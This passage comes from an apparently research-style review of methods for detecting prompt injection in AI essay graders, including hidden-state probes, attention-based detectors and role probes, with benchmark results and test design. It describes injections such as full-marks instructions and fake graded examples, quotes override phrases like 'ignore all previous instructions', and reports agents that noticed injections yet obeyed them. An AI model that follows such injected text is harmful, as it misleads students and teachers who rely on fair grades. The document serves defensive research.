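The evidence on these methods comes from chat tasks and agents, so each would need new labels or recalibration before a school could use it on a grader.

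### Instructions in text that should contain only data

TaskTracker, an early method from Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), compares a model's hidden states before and after it reads external text. The difference should look unusual if the text has changed the model's task, which the developers called task drift.

*PIShield* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that this approach may miss an injection closely related to the original task, such as an instruction to answer the same question incorrectly. An instruction to give full marks is of this kind, since a grader that obeys it is still grading.

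PIShield looks for any instruction in text that should contain only data. Zou and colleagues reasoned that a model trained to follow instructions must represent instructions differently from ordinary prose. They assembled 20,000 training texts of up to 10,000 words. Half were clean texts from Wikipedia and from Alpaca, a collection of instructions with short accompanying texts. They made the other half by inserting Alpaca instructions into clean texts.

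They ran Llama-3.1-8B on every text, recorded the last token's hidden state at each layer, and trained a linear probe for each layer. They used a fifth of the texts, held out from training, to choose the layer with the most accurate probe. Their plot of the clean and injected texts uses layer 14. Several middle and later layers worked well, but the final layer was not the best, perhaps because its hidden states are specialised for predicting the next token.

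The probe flagged an average of 0.5% of the texts in six clean sets, mostly from question answering, and missed an average of 1.4% of the attacks in eight other sets. TaskTracker did much worse on long documents, flagging 86% of the clean texts in one set and 71% in another, compared with 2% and 0% for PIShield.

PIGuard, the text classifier that caught 94% of the handwritten instructions in Li and colleagues' student answers, missed 70% of the injections in these tests. A detector's error rate on one set of attacks is therefore a poor guide to its error rate on another, and this applies to PIShield too.

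PIShield gives the model only the suspect text, without the task. A grader's host would therefore have to process each submission an extra time, although this took only 0.03 seconds per text in the tests. The rubric also can't affect the probe's score, which is the same whether the grader later obeys the injected text or ignores it.

Zou and colleagues acknowledge that harmless instructions in the data can cause false alarms. Student work often contains such instructions. A lab report may explain how to prepare a solution, and a persuasive essay may tell its readers to vote. PIShield can also miss fabricated graded examples, because they contain no command to the grader. But each one includes an exam question, which the model might represent as a request, so PIShield could still catch some.

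InstructDetector (Wen et al., 2025) also looks for instructions in outside text. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) describes it as combining hidden states with gradients, which measure how much a result would change if an internal number changed slightly.

### Exposure to an injection in a long conversation

An agent's context is more complicated because it contains several tool results and replies in a row. Dong and colleagues trained probes to predict whether the latest tool result contains an injected instruction, a condition they call exposure. They used AgentDojo, a test environment in which agents handle simulated banking, travel bookings, office work and workplace chat.

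Dong and colleagues combined these four environments with four system prompts and six attack wordings, which gave 92 usable settings. They trained the probes on eight of these settings. The strictest test used 16 settings whose environment, system prompt and attack wording were all new to the probe. Many of the clean examples came from the same settings as the attacks, because the injection doesn't reach an agent that never opens the poisoned email.

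Across eight models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, the best probes reached an AUROC of 0.934 to 0.979 on the strict test. The best layer was the second of 32 in one model and much later in others. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose each model's best layer by its results on the same test. The signal seems easy to find, since a probe for Qwen3-8B reached 0.909 with only 256 training examples.

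The two studies differ on whether the signal depends on instruction training. Zou and colleagues found no layer that worked well in the version of Llama-3.1-8B without instruction training, and concluded that this training is critical. Dong and colleagues found a strong signal in two Qwen models before instruction training, with AUROCs of 0.964 and 0.945. One possible reason is that their six attack wordings are fairly distinctive. A model could represent phrases such as "ignore your previous instructions" as unusual without having learned to follow instructions.

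Dong and colleagues tried to find out what the probe's signal corresponds to, because a probe that predicts exposure may not be detecting anything like the thought "this is an attack". They wrote 128 statements and measured how strongly each model endorsed them at the start of its reasoning. They then ranked the statements by how well the endorsements tracked the probe's scores and predicted exposure.

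The statement that prompt-injection risk is present ranked anywhere from third to 87th. For Qwen3-8B, the best match was the statement that a tool output contains a directive about how the model should respond. This describes an instruction in an odd place, which an honest essay can also contain. The endorsements only correlate with the probe's scores, so they don't show what the probe uses.

### Models that register an injection and still fail to resist

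Dong and colleagues also tested whether a strong signal of exposure prevents the attack from working. They had a language model repeatedly rewrite injected instructions and kept the versions that hijacked the agent. Without retraining, the probes detected exposure to these attacks with an AUROC of 0.999 on Qwen3-8B and 0.992 on Gemma-4-31B, so the agents obeyed injections even though their hidden states contained clear evidence of them.

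To see what happens in between, the researchers examined 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B faced an injection and the probe flagged it. GPT-5.4 read the agent's written reasoning and its next action, then sorted each turn into one of three groups:

| What the agent did | Turns | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the risk in its reasoning but took no effective defensive action | 298 | 47.0% |
| Did not discuss the risk | 196 | 30.9% |
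| Recognised the risk and acted safely | 140 | 22.1% |

In 47.0% of these turns, GPT-5.4 judged that the agent wrote about the danger but didn't act on it. This figure doesn't measure how many attacks succeeded, because GPT-5.4 judged one turn at a time without seeing how the task ended, and an agent that fails to defend itself at one turn may still not complete the attack. The turns also came from two of the hardest settings, on a model that was unusually easy to hijack. Even with these limits, the result means that a grader that mentions an injection in its feedback may not have resisted it.

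An attack can fail even when the agent does not recognise the risk and act safely. When an agent did both, the attack failed 92.9% of the time. Such turns accounted for only 47.8% of failed attacks, so more than half of the failures had some other explanation.

Dong and colleagues then used the probe to trigger a defence. When its score passed 0.5, they inserted a short passage at the start of the agent's reasoning, saying that it had just seen untrusted content and must not carry out tasks from it. On the hardest settings, this cut Qwen3-8B's attack success rate from 47.2% to 2.9%. Inserting the passage at every turn worked about as well against attacks, but the agent completed only 54.3% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 69.1% when the probe triggered the insertion.

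A grader would probably gain less from such selective warnings. Li and colleagues' always-on warnings changed the scores of honest answers by less than 1%, so using a probe to limit them would prevent little harm. The warnings also did little against fabricated examples, and showing them selectively wouldn't obviously change that.

### Separate probes for presence and success

Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, trained one probe to detect injections and another to predict whether the model would follow them, which they call a breach. Both probes use attention weights rather than hidden states. For each head, BASIS calculates

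ρ = S_ins / (S_ins + S_data + ε)

For each head, ρ = S_ins / (S_ins + S_data + ε), where S_ins is the last prompt token's total attention to the instructions, S_data is its total attention to the data, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If a head puts 0.3 of its attention on the instructions, 0.5 on the data and 0.2 on formatting tokens, ρ is 0.3/0.8, or about 0.38. Attention Tracker averages a few heads, but in BASIS each probe learns its own weight for every head, with a penalty that sets most weights to zero.

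Qin and colleagues trained the presence probe on clean and injected prompts. They trained the breach probe only on injected prompts, using fixed rules to label whether the model had followed each injection. The tasks were sentiment classification, translation, summarisation and reading comprehension, and the six models had 0.6 to 32 billion parameters.

The presence probe detected injections with an AUROC of 1.000. Attention Tracker also scored 1.000 on every model, so these injections were easy to detect. But when Qin and colleagues used the presence probe's score to separate successful attacks from failed ones, the AUROC was only 0.707, compared with 0.953 for the breach probe.

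This difference shows how much information about success a presence score can leave out. The same attention weights contained that information, and training on the right labels was enough to extract it. A single probe trained on all the prompts with breach labels reached 0.949, so using two probes added very little.

The two probes also rely on different heads. For Qwen3-8B, the presence probe typically used about 10 heads and the breach probe 100 to 300. For Mistral-Nemo, the presence probe's heads were mostly in early layers and the breach probe's were mostly in middle and late layers. This fits Yu and colleagues' finding that a model acting as an agent can distinguish instructions from data several layers before the distinction affects its choice of action.

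BASIS rejects a prompt only if both probes give it a high score. In one test on sentiment classification with Qwen3-8B, 178 of 500 injected prompts succeeded and 322 had no effect. BASIS let through about 8 of the successful prompts and blocked about 40 (12%) of the ineffective ones. A detector that rejects every injection would have blocked all 500. BASIS did less well on translation, where it blocked 31% of the ineffective prompts.

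An attacker who can see the probe's scores can use them to find text that it misses. Qin and colleagues ran an automated search for text that would hijack the model while keeping the breach score low. The search hijacked the model with 45 of 50 prompts, and BASIS missed 12 of those. PIShield did better in a similar test, missing at most 2% of the attacks. Text optimised to evade BASIS's presence probe never got past the full system. Text that hijacks a model may be hard to disguise as something other than an instruction, but it can apparently be made to look like an instruction that will fail. A student in an exam would need access to the grader to run such a search.

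A school's choice between the two probes depends on what it wants to find. An injection that the grader ignores may still be misconduct, and only a presence detector would reveal it. If the school cares only about the grade, a breach detector would spare teachers from checking attempts that had no effect.

### Role probes

Ye and colleagues' role probes estimate whether the model represents a piece of text as written by the system, the user, a tool or the model itself. Users and tools write differently, so a probe trained on real conversations might learn their styles instead of the effect of the role tags.

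To avoid this, Ye and colleagues put the same passages of ordinary web text inside each role's tags. Because the words were identical, a probe could only learn what the tags do to the hidden states. They trained a linear probe at every layer on 1,250 passages per model, and usually report results from the middle layers. The probe gives each token a probability for each role, and the token's Userness is its probability for the user role.

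They then applied the probes to text whose style did not match its tags. On four models, user-style messages inside tool tags still had an average Userness of 76% to 88%, and the probability of the tool role never exceeded 20%.

Ye and colleagues also tested whether this confusion predicts successful attacks. An agent had to summarise a web page that contained a command to send a secret file to an outside server. They wrapped the command in 212 framings, some of which simply stated that the following text came from the user, and ran 1,000 attempts. They averaged Userness over the command alone, excluding the framing.

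The attack success rate rose from 2% in the group of attempts with the lowest Userness to 70% in the group with the highest. Userness is measured before the agent produces any output, so it could in principle be used to warn of a successful attack.

The framing might have raised Userness and attack success separately, for example because a confident framing is more persuasive. Ye and colleagues found that Userness still predicted success among framings that claimed the same role, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Their attacks with fake reasoning, text written to resemble the model's own thoughts, provide stronger evidence. Rewriting this text in a different style while keeping the argument cut the success rate from 61% to 10% and also reduced the model's tendency to represent the text as its own reasoning.

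Ye and colleagues suggest detecting injections by looking for a mismatch between a text's true role and its measured role, but they did not build such a detector. It would be especially suited to catching fabricated graded examples, which work by resembling the teacher's own. A high reading for "written by the teacher" inside a submission would be suspicious regardless of the wording.

The existing probes can't provide that reading, because many grading prompts put the rubric and the submission in the same user message, where both should have high Userness. A grader would need probes that distinguish the teacher's part of the prompt from the student's. The position of the text could interfere with these probes, since Ye and colleagues found that text looks less like a system message to the model the later it appears, even when they add system tags.

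### Words the model could say

The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2026, produces words instead of a score. Gupta and Tembey describe it as translating a model's hidden states into vocabulary tokens for concepts the model could mention later. Its developers report a case in which it showed that a model had internally identified retrieved text as a prompt injection.

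Of the methods here, translating hidden states into words comes closest to measuring whether a model recognizes an injection. In Wanjura and colleagues' trials, Claude Opus 4.5's grades almost never changed, and its responses almost never mentioned the injections. If its hidden states at the injected text translated into words such as "injection" or "manipulation", that would suggest the model had detected the injections but not acted on them.

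One reported case doesn't show how often the lens works. The words it produces also need interpreting, because an honest essay about prompt injection would produce words for the same concepts. Gupta and Tembey, who retested five of these methods under the same conditions, had to train a probe on clean and injected prompts to turn the lens into a detector. The labels for such a probe record whether a prompt contains an injection, so its accuracy measures how well it detects injections, even if its inputs reflect whether the model recognized them.

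### Combining three signals

RAP-ID needs no trained classifier. Yang and colleagues assume that an injection has to imitate the system prompt and take attention away from it. They calculate three quantities for each token.

Directive likeness, DL, compares the token's key vector with the average key vector of 50 system prompts. It is their cosine similarity (1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated) minus a small margin, with negative results set to 0. Counterfactual gain, CG, is the token's attention to the user's text divided by its attention to the system prompt. Policy conflict, PC, rises when the model becomes more likely to produce one of about 2,000 words associated with topics such as violence or hate. The token's score is

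25 × DL × log(1 + CG) + PC

and the score for the whole prompt is the highest of any token.

Suppose a token has DL = 0.02 and no policy conflict. If it gives three times as much attention to the user's text as to the system prompt, its score is 25 × 0.02 × log 4, or 0.69, which is above the threshold of 0.566 that Yang and colleagues used for Qwen3-8B. If it gives the user's text only half as much attention as the system prompt, the score falls to 0.20. Because the first two signals are multiplied, text that sounds like an instruction adds little to the score unless it also draws attention.

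On Qwen3-8B, RAP-ID flagged 1.4% and 2.4% of the prompts in two harmless sets, while Attention Tracker flagged 62% and 49%. But RAP-ID also missed more attacks in InjecAgent, a benchmark for agents that use tools, where it caught only 26% of the injections and Attention Tracker caught 81%. In another benchmark, RAP-ID caught 99%.

When Yang and colleagues removed the attention term, RAP-ID flagged 98% of the prompts in one of the harmless sets. They take this as evidence that attention is needed to distinguish following an instruction from overriding one. But they kept the same threshold after removing the term, so part of the increase may reflect higher scores overall.

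The formula would need substantial changes for grading. The third signal would usually miss an instruction to give full marks, because such an instruction doesn't involve violence or hate. The second signal would have to be the ratio of attention on the submission to attention on the rubric, and a long honest essay could raise that ratio just as it lowers Attention Tracker's focus score.

### Labels for a grader

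Adapting these methods means collecting different kinds of examples.

| Method | New labels or examples for a grader |
|---|---|
| PIShield and InstructDetector | Submissions with and without injected text, including honest ones that contain or quote instructions |
| Dong and colleagues' exposure probe | The same submissions, placed in complete grading prompts |
| BASIS | Clean and injected grading prompts, and whether each injection changed the grade |
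| Role probes | Identical neutral passages in the teacher's and the student's parts of the prompt |
| Jacobian lens | None to produce words, but labelled submissions to turn them into a detector |
| RAP-ID | Typical rubrics for comparison, and labelled submissions to set the threshold |

Labels for whether an injection is present are easy to produce by adding injections to real student answers, as Li and colleagues did. Some of the injections should be fabricated graded examples, since a probe trained only on commands may not detect them. For role probes, the rubric should come before the submission in half of the prompts and after it in the other half. Otherwise the probe could learn the position of the text instead of its source.

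Labels for influence take more work to produce, because each answer must be graded repeatedly with and without the injection. In one of Qin and colleagues' tests, the breach probe's AUROC stayed above 0.95 with just 100 training examples. Grading both versions of 100 answers five times each would take 1,000 calls, which is feasible. A probe for a grader might need more examples, because an injection can change a score by a little or a lot, while the rules in *BASIS* only determined whether the model had followed an instruction.

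The examples must also include both successful and failed injections. Li and colleagues' handwritten instructions raised every score on Llama-3.1-8B, so they would provide no failures. Adding weaker attacks would help, but if the failures and successes used different wordings, the probe could learn to distinguish the wordings instead of the outcomes. Using wordings that sometimes work and sometimes don't would be safer.

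Answers that already earn full marks need separate treatment because an influence label would group them with failed attacks even if the grader obeyed the injected instruction. A researcher could leave them out, or label them by whether the grader followed the instruction, when its explanation makes that clear.

Upgrading the model changes its hidden states and attention weights, so every probe needs retraining. Labels for whether an injection is present remain valid, but labels for whether it influenced the grader must be collected again because the new grader may resist injections that the old one followed.

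## What the detection scores measure

An AUROC for separating injected from clean text usually counts both successful and failed attacks, so two detectors can get the same score by catching different attacks. In October 2026, Gupta and Tembey reported a case of this after running five detection methods on the same prompts and splitting the attacks by whether the model had followed the injected instructions.

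### Five methods on the same attacks

The two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, were each tested on 2,000 attacks and 1,000 benign controls. Every prompt consisted of a trusted task, such as summarising a document, followed by the document. In the attacks, the document contained an instruction to do something else, such as revealing the system prompt. The controls used ordinary documents, such as an extract from Jordanian labour law.

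Two runs of another model, GPT-5.6-luna, judged whether each attack had worked by comparing the response with what the attacker had asked for. A further check settled disagreements and doubtful cases. An attack counted as successful only if the response visibly carried out the injected instructions, so quoting, translating or refusing them did not count. 800 attacks succeeded on Qwen and 569 on Gemma. None of the detectors were trained on these labels.

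The table gives each method's AUROC for separating the successful attacks from the controls, and for separating the failed attacks from the same controls.

| Method | Qwen: successful | Qwen: failed | Gemma: successful | Gemma: failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe (Dong and colleagues) | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
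| Jacobian lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

Attention Tracker, which measures how much attention the model shifts away from its task, was best at detecting successful attacks on both models but mediocre on failed ones. PIShield, a probe trained to tell injected text from clean text, was best at detecting failed attacks but missed many of the successful ones on Qwen. Whichever kind of attack each of the five methods detected better on one model, it also detected better on the other.

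The overall figures don't show this difference. Across all 2,000 Qwen attacks, Attention Tracker scored 0.794 and PIShield 0.793. The scores are this close only because 40% of the sampled attacks succeeded, a share that Gupta and Tembey had set as their target. If 10% had succeeded and the figures in the table stayed the same, Attention Tracker would have scored 0.72 and PIShield 0.87. At 70%, the scores would have been reversed. An overall AUROC therefore depends partly on how vulnerable the test model was, so a school can't use it to choose a detector for a grader that resists more or fewer attacks than the test model did.

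### Recognition and influence

Gupta and Tembey suggest that the methods pick up two kinds of signal, recognition and influence. PIShield and the Jacobian lens may reflect recognition, which is strongest when an injection is blatant. Blatant injections are also easy for the model to reject, so these signals can peak on attacks that fail. The other three methods may reflect influence, because they measure how the untrusted text enters the response or how much authority the model gives it.

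Attention Tracker's average scores on Qwen fit this reading. The document received 81% of the selected heads' combined attention to the task and document when an attack succeeded, and 48% when it failed. PIShield's average score was instead higher on failed attacks (0.86) than on successful ones (0.59).

Two earlier results suggest the same thing. Qin and colleagues' presence probe was much worse than their breach probe at telling successful attacks from failed ones. In Ye and colleagues' tests of fake reasoning, 9% of attempts succeeded among those the model represented least strongly as its own thoughts, compared with 90% among those it represented most strongly that way.

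PIShield's results can't establish that a model recognizes an injection, since its training labels record only whether one is present. The Jacobian lens should come closer to measuring recognition, but in this comparison it also used the first 20 tokens of the response. A model that resists an attack may start by describing it, as Gemma did when it mentioned "jailbreak techniques" in one reply. The lens could then find attack-related concepts in the refusal, which would raise its score on failed attacks even if the model hadn't detected anything unusual while processing the document.

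### Other explanations for the difference

Each figure in the table compares a group of attacks with clean text, not successful attacks with failed ones. The successful and failed attacks also differ in more than their outcome, most obviously in wording.

Suppose 1,000 attacks use a blunt command that works 10% of the time, and another 1,000 use a subtle request that works 60% of the time. A detector scores every blunt command 0.9 and every subtle request 0.5. Its average score is then 0.56 for the 700 successful attacks and 0.78 for the 1,300 failed ones. The detector seems to score failed attacks higher, but among attacks with the same wording, its score is unrelated to the outcome.

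The published examples suggest this could have happened. One failed attack on Qwen told the model to "ignore all previous instructions and system rules". A successful one, an internal note in a support ticket, asked for the addresses of administrator pages instead of a summary. A classifier that reads only the words might also score the failed attack higher. Running such a classifier on the same two groups would show how much of PIShield's pattern comes from wording alone.

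Gupta and Tembey also replaced 53 failed attacks on Qwen and 234 on Gemma with stronger versions that succeeded. The stronger versions added a directive to treat the embedded instruction as "the controlling request". They make up 7% of the successful attacks on Qwen and 41% of those on Gemma, so a detector that reacts to the added wording would gain much more on Gemma. Attention Tracker's advantage on successful attacks was almost the same on both models (0.26 and 0.25), so the replacements probably don't explain it. The exposure probe's advantage was 0.06 on Qwen and 0.24 on Gemma, so the replacements might explain its advantage on Gemma.

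Length is harder to rule out. The attacks and controls had the same headings and layout, but their lengths may have differed. If successful injections tended to be in longer documents, Attention Tracker would score them higher for that reason alone.

Random mistakes by the judging model would mix the two groups and make the difference between them look smaller than it is. Systematic mistakes would be a bigger concern because they could make the difference look larger, for example if the judge were more likely to label a blatant attack a failure.

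The methods also differed from their published versions. PIShield normally takes only the suspect text as input, but here it was given the whole prompt. The role probe measured how closely the document resembled a system message, whereas Ye and colleagues measured resemblance to a user's message in their agent tests. The exposure probe was trained on long agent conversations from AgentDojo but tested on single prompts. The table is therefore a poor guide to which published method is best. Gupta and Tembey describe their study as an early indicator. They work at Operant AI, a security vendor, but they have shared their data, so others can check the analysis.

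Successful attacks in this study usually made the model abandon its task, whereas a grader that obeys an injection still produces a grade. Attention may shift less in that case, but the study did not test this because it included no grading prompts.

### How a probe can learn the wrong thing

A classifier learns whatever separates its training examples, even if that isn't the property its designers care about. Machine-learning researchers call this shortcut learning. If all the injected essays in a training set came from a history course and all the clean ones from chemistry, a probe could score perfectly by distinguishing the two subjects.

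*When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) describes how a near-perfect result can mislead. The researchers studied Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads screenshots as well as text, as it stepped through 80 recorded web-browsing sessions. In one set of tests, the attacker's command appeared as a banner on the screenshot, and a linear probe separated these steps from clean ones with an AUC (another name for AUROC) of 0.998. The researchers then replaced the banner's words, kept its position, font and colour, and ran the same probe again.

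| Banner | AUC against clean steps | AUC of the real attack against this banner |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's command | 0.998 | |
| Scrambled gibberish | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| A harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| A coloured rectangle without text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe distinguished banners with text from empty ones, but not commands from gibberish. It was somewhat better at distinguishing commands from harmless instructions, so its scores may reflect a little of the text's meaning. The test used only 20 sessions and five harmless instructions, and the gibberish kept the punctuation and mix of characters of the real attacks.

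The probes reached only 0.705 and 0.771 when the command was in the text of the web page or in a tool result. A classifier that used four simple numbers about each step, including its length, reached 1.000. This perfect score was inevitable because one of the numbers was the difference in length from the clean version of the prompt, which is zero for every clean prompt and positive for every injected one. That difference isn't available in practice, but the result means that a detector could pass this test without using the content of the injection. When the researchers compared the attacks with harmless text of roughly the same length, the probes gave the harmless text the higher score in 70% and 85% of the sessions.

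The most thorough study of these shortcuts examines the exposure probe. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) followed Dong and colleagues' method on six open models in AgentDojo. They first built a classifier from seven numbers describing position in the conversation and text length, without access to the model or the words. It reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 because AgentDojo's injections arrive at predictable moments and make the tool result longer.

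Kale and Vishwanath then tested the probe on cases where those clues no longer helped. These included the attack's "clean twin", which is the same moment in the same task without the injection, and a look-alike, which is a harmless notice in the same formatted block as the attack. They also tried a harmless instruction to a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. Finally, they retrained the probe after adding clean twins and look-alikes to its clean examples and removing the formatting from some attacks. The table gives the median across the six models of the share of cases flagged, in applications the probes had seen in training.

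| Case | Standard training | Training with matched examples |
|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 80% | 17% |
| Harmless look-alike | 98% | 11% |
| Harmless instruction to a person | 90% | 33% |
| Attack without its usual formatting | 98% | 96% |

Better training examples removed most of the false alarms and barely reduced detection. The clean examples helped most when they came from the same moments as the attacks. In a separate comparison, adding these clean twins to the training data cut the false alarm rate on twins from 57% to 22%, while adding the same number of clean moments from elsewhere in the conversation cut it only to 45%.

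In new applications, the retrained probe still raised few false alarms, flagging 6% of clean twins and 10% of look-alikes, but it caught only 58% of the attacks without formatting. A school that trained a probe on one course and used it on another might likewise see few false alarms and assume the detector is reliable, while it misses a large share of the injections.

The same training examples also helped a plain text classifier, which separated AgentDojo's attacks from their clean versions at least as well as the probe did, without using any hidden states. In new applications, which detector caught more attacks depended on how the threshold was set. With a threshold carried over from the training applications, the probe caught 82% of successful attacks and the text classifier 38%. When the threshold was set on the new application's own traffic, the text classifier caught 87% and the probe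 74%. A school that can set a threshold on its own students' answers therefore has less reason to use the model's hidden states.

Probes for harmful requests have a related weakness. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that they mainly learn instruction-like phrasing and trigger words, and that they do poorly once researchers control for these patterns.

### Holding out whole datasets

Researchers usually test a detector on examples held out of training. But if those examples come from the same datasets as the training examples, any shortcut that works in training also works in the test.

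Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested linear probes on 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets of injections, jailbreaks, harmful requests and ordinary text. With the usual random split, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUC of 0.996. When the probe was tested on each dataset after training only on the others, its AUC fell to 0.912. Across four models, the drop was between 8.0 and 16.5 percentage points. Results for a single dataset could vary far more between models. On InjecAgent, the probe caught 98.9% of the attacks with Llama-3.1-8B and none with the small Qwen-3.5-2B.

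Most of the datasets were either entirely malicious or entirely benign, so a probe could often predict a prompt's label by identifying which dataset it came from. A classifier using the model's internal features identified the correct dataset 96.6% of the time.

This makes shortcuts a plausible cause of the drop, but Fomin stops short of claiming that they are. Removing 14 features that looked like shortcuts changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, perhaps because other features carried the same information. A large drop also remained when the comparison used only datasets that mixed malicious and benign prompts. Part of the drop may simply mean that each dataset contains kinds of attack that the others lack. For a school, the cause matters less than the size, since new courses bring both new topics and new attacks. (Fomin works at Zenity, another security vendor.)

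Detectors that use attention may generalize to new datasets better than those that use hidden states. Kawasaki and Lee trained detectors on one of four datasets and tested them on the other three. A classifier that used hidden states had an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.99 on new examples from its own dataset, but averaged 0.58 on the others, not much better than chance. Attention Tracker averaged 0.75 on the others, and a version that gave every attention head its own weight averaged 0.79. Kawasaki and Lee suggest that attention weights contain less information about particular keywords, so a classifier is less able to rely on them.

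They also found that on AgentDojo, about 42% of the heads in a small Qwen model gave more attention to the user's instruction when an injection was present, not less. Attention Tracker's selection rule excludes such heads. The AgentDojo set had only 51 samples, so the percentage is rough, but the result is another reason to select heads using real grading prompts.

### Defences that block helpful instructions

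A detector can also do harm when it correctly identifies an instruction but wrongly treats it as an attack. Most agent benchmarks can't reveal this error, because the outside text in them contains few instructions apart from the injected ones. On these benchmarks, a defence that ignores every instruction it finds will appear to stop attacks without doing harm.

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark without this flaw. In each of its 60 tasks, the agent has to follow at least one helpful instruction from an outside source, such as a request to log in before paying. Without any defence or attack, an agent based on GPT-4o completed 53% of the tasks. The agent completed none when a text classifier from ProtectAI filtered what it read, and 10% with PIGuard.

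With PromptGuard 2, by contrast, the agent completed 60% of the tasks when there was no attack, but 27% of attacks still succeeded, compared with 38% without a defence. The agent also completed far fewer tasks under attack, because the defence discarded the whole tool result whenever it found an injection. A school that rejected a whole essay over one flagged sentence would lose the rest of the student's work in the same way.

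None of the ten defences in *AgentDyn* reads attention weights or hidden states, so the benchmark doesn't show how well detectors based on internal signals would work. Kale and Vishwanath's tests produced false alarms on harmless instructions, which suggests that such detectors can fail in the same way as the *AgentDyn* defences.

PIGuard's false-alarm rate depends heavily on the honest texts in the test. It wrongly flagged only about one in 200 of the honest student answers that Li, Filippov and colleagues collected. Short answers about science or artificial intelligence rarely contain instructions. A course in which students write laboratory protocols, user manuals or code comments would be closer to *AgentDyn*, so a low false-alarm rate from the chemistry class would not predict the rate there.

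### A fair test for graders

A test for graders can combine the best parts of these designs. It would start with real student answers and make several versions of each that differ only in the added text.

| Version of the submission | Correct result for a presence detector | Correct result for an influence detector |
|---|---|---|
| The original answer | No flag | No flag |
| With an injected instruction | Flag | Flag only if the score changes |
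| With harmless text of the same length, in the same place and format | No flag | No flag |
| With an injection quoted as an example | No flag | Flag only if the grader obeys the quotation |
| With fabricated graded examples | Flag | Flag only if the score changes |
| With the same practice questions and answers, but no scores | No flag | No flag |

The harmless insertions serve the same purpose as Kale and Vishwanath's look-alikes. If a detector flags them as often as the injections, it is reacting to length, position or format. The unscored practice questions are the equivalent check for fabricated examples. Checking the quotations requires essays in which an example of an injection belongs, such as essays on computer security.

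The injections should appear at the beginning, middle and end of the answers, in several wordings. Each wording should succeed on some answers and fail on others, so that a difference in wording can't be mistaken for a difference in outcome, as it could in Gupta and Tembey's comparison. Some wordings should be new to the detector, although even these don't test it against attackers who adapt to it, and such attackers can weaken a detector.

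A detector should be tested on whole courses that were kept out of its training, along with their rubrics. The answers used by Li, Filippov and colleagues come from four subjects, so a detector could be trained on three and tested on the fourth, rotating which subject is held out. The layer, heads and threshold must also be chosen using only the three training subjects. Otherwise information about the held-out subject leaks into the detector, and the test result will be better than a school could expect in a new course.

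The test should include simple baselines. One is a classifier that uses only the length of the submission and the position of the rubric, and another uses only the text. A third could use the grader's uncertainty about the score, if the provider makes the probabilities available.

Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, show why the third is worth including. They trained probes on ordinary agent runs to predict wrong tool calls, then tested them under attack. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.695 in ordinary runs to 0.431, worse than chance, in the system override condition. Entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, still had an AUROC of 0.758 in that condition. This was their most extreme result, and most of the other differences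 between the probe and the simple measures were too small to be conclusive. But a probe that learned to spot a grader's ordinary mistakes could fail in the same way on the mistakes that an injection causes.

Finally, researchers should break down the results by how much the grade changed. They would grade every version several times and sort the injected submissions into groups, for example those whose average grade changed no more than it does between repeated runs, those that gained about one point, and those that gained two or more. A detector that flags 90% of the submissions in every group is good at detecting the presence of an injection, but its flags don't indicate whether the grade changed. One that flags 10% of the first group, 60% of the second and 95% of the third is measuring something close to influence. With 100 answers from each of four courses, six versions of each answer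 and five gradings per version, the test would take 12,000 grading calls.

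## Whether a clear reading certifies a grade

Suppose that a detector finds little sign of an injection in an essay and puts it on the safe side of the threshold. The school would like to treat this clear reading as permission to release the grade without anyone reading the essay. To justify that, it has to get from the reading to the grade in four steps:

1. The signal of an injection is low.
2. So no injected text influenced the grade.
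3. So the grade follows the rubric.
4. So the grade is right.

Each "so" needs its own evidence, because each claim can be true while the next one is false.

### From a low signal to no influence

Even the first claim holds only if the detector took its measurements from the call that produced the grade, rather than from a smaller model used in place of a hosted grader.

Whether a clear reading supports "no influence" then depends on how many injections the detector misses, which published test scores often understate for new courses and new attacks. But suppose a school runs a good detector on 10,000 submissions, and 1% of them contain an injection, about the share of résumés in which Zhang and colleagues found hidden text. The detector flags 95% of the injected submissions and 5% of the clean ones.

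Suppose also that the grader misgrades 10% of clean submissions (an invented figure) and 57% of injected ones (roughly the share of attempts that raised a score in Li, Filippov and colleagues' tests). Finally, assume that within each group, the detector is equally likely to flag a submission whether or not the grader misgrades it.

| Group | Submissions | Injected | Misgraded | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
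| All | 10,000 | 100 | 1,047 | 10.5% |
| Flagged | 590 | 95 | About 104 | 17.6% |
| Passed | 9,410 | 5 | About 943 | 10.0% |

A clear reading is very strong evidence that a submission contains no injection, since only about one in 1,900 of the passed submissions has one, but it is almost no evidence that the grade is right. Screening lowers the error rate from 10.5% to 10.0%, and a perfect detector would lower it no further, because the grader would still misgrade 10% of clean submissions.

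The result would be different if injections were common. If a trick spread among students and appeared in 40% of submissions, the error rate would be 28.8% before screening and 11.6% among the submissions that passed. Screening would prevent most of the errors, but the rate still couldn't fall below the grader's ordinary error rate of 10%.

When injections are few, it hardly matters whether the detector tends to miss the ones that work, because the error rate among passed submissions rounds to 10.0% whether the grader misgrades all five missed injections or none. A link between false alarms and ordinary grading errors would matter more. If the detector tended to flag unusual essays, and 30% of its 495 false alarms had wrong grades, the error rate among passed submissions would fall to about 9.0%, and most of the benefit would come from wrongly flagging clean essays.

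### From no influence to following the rubric

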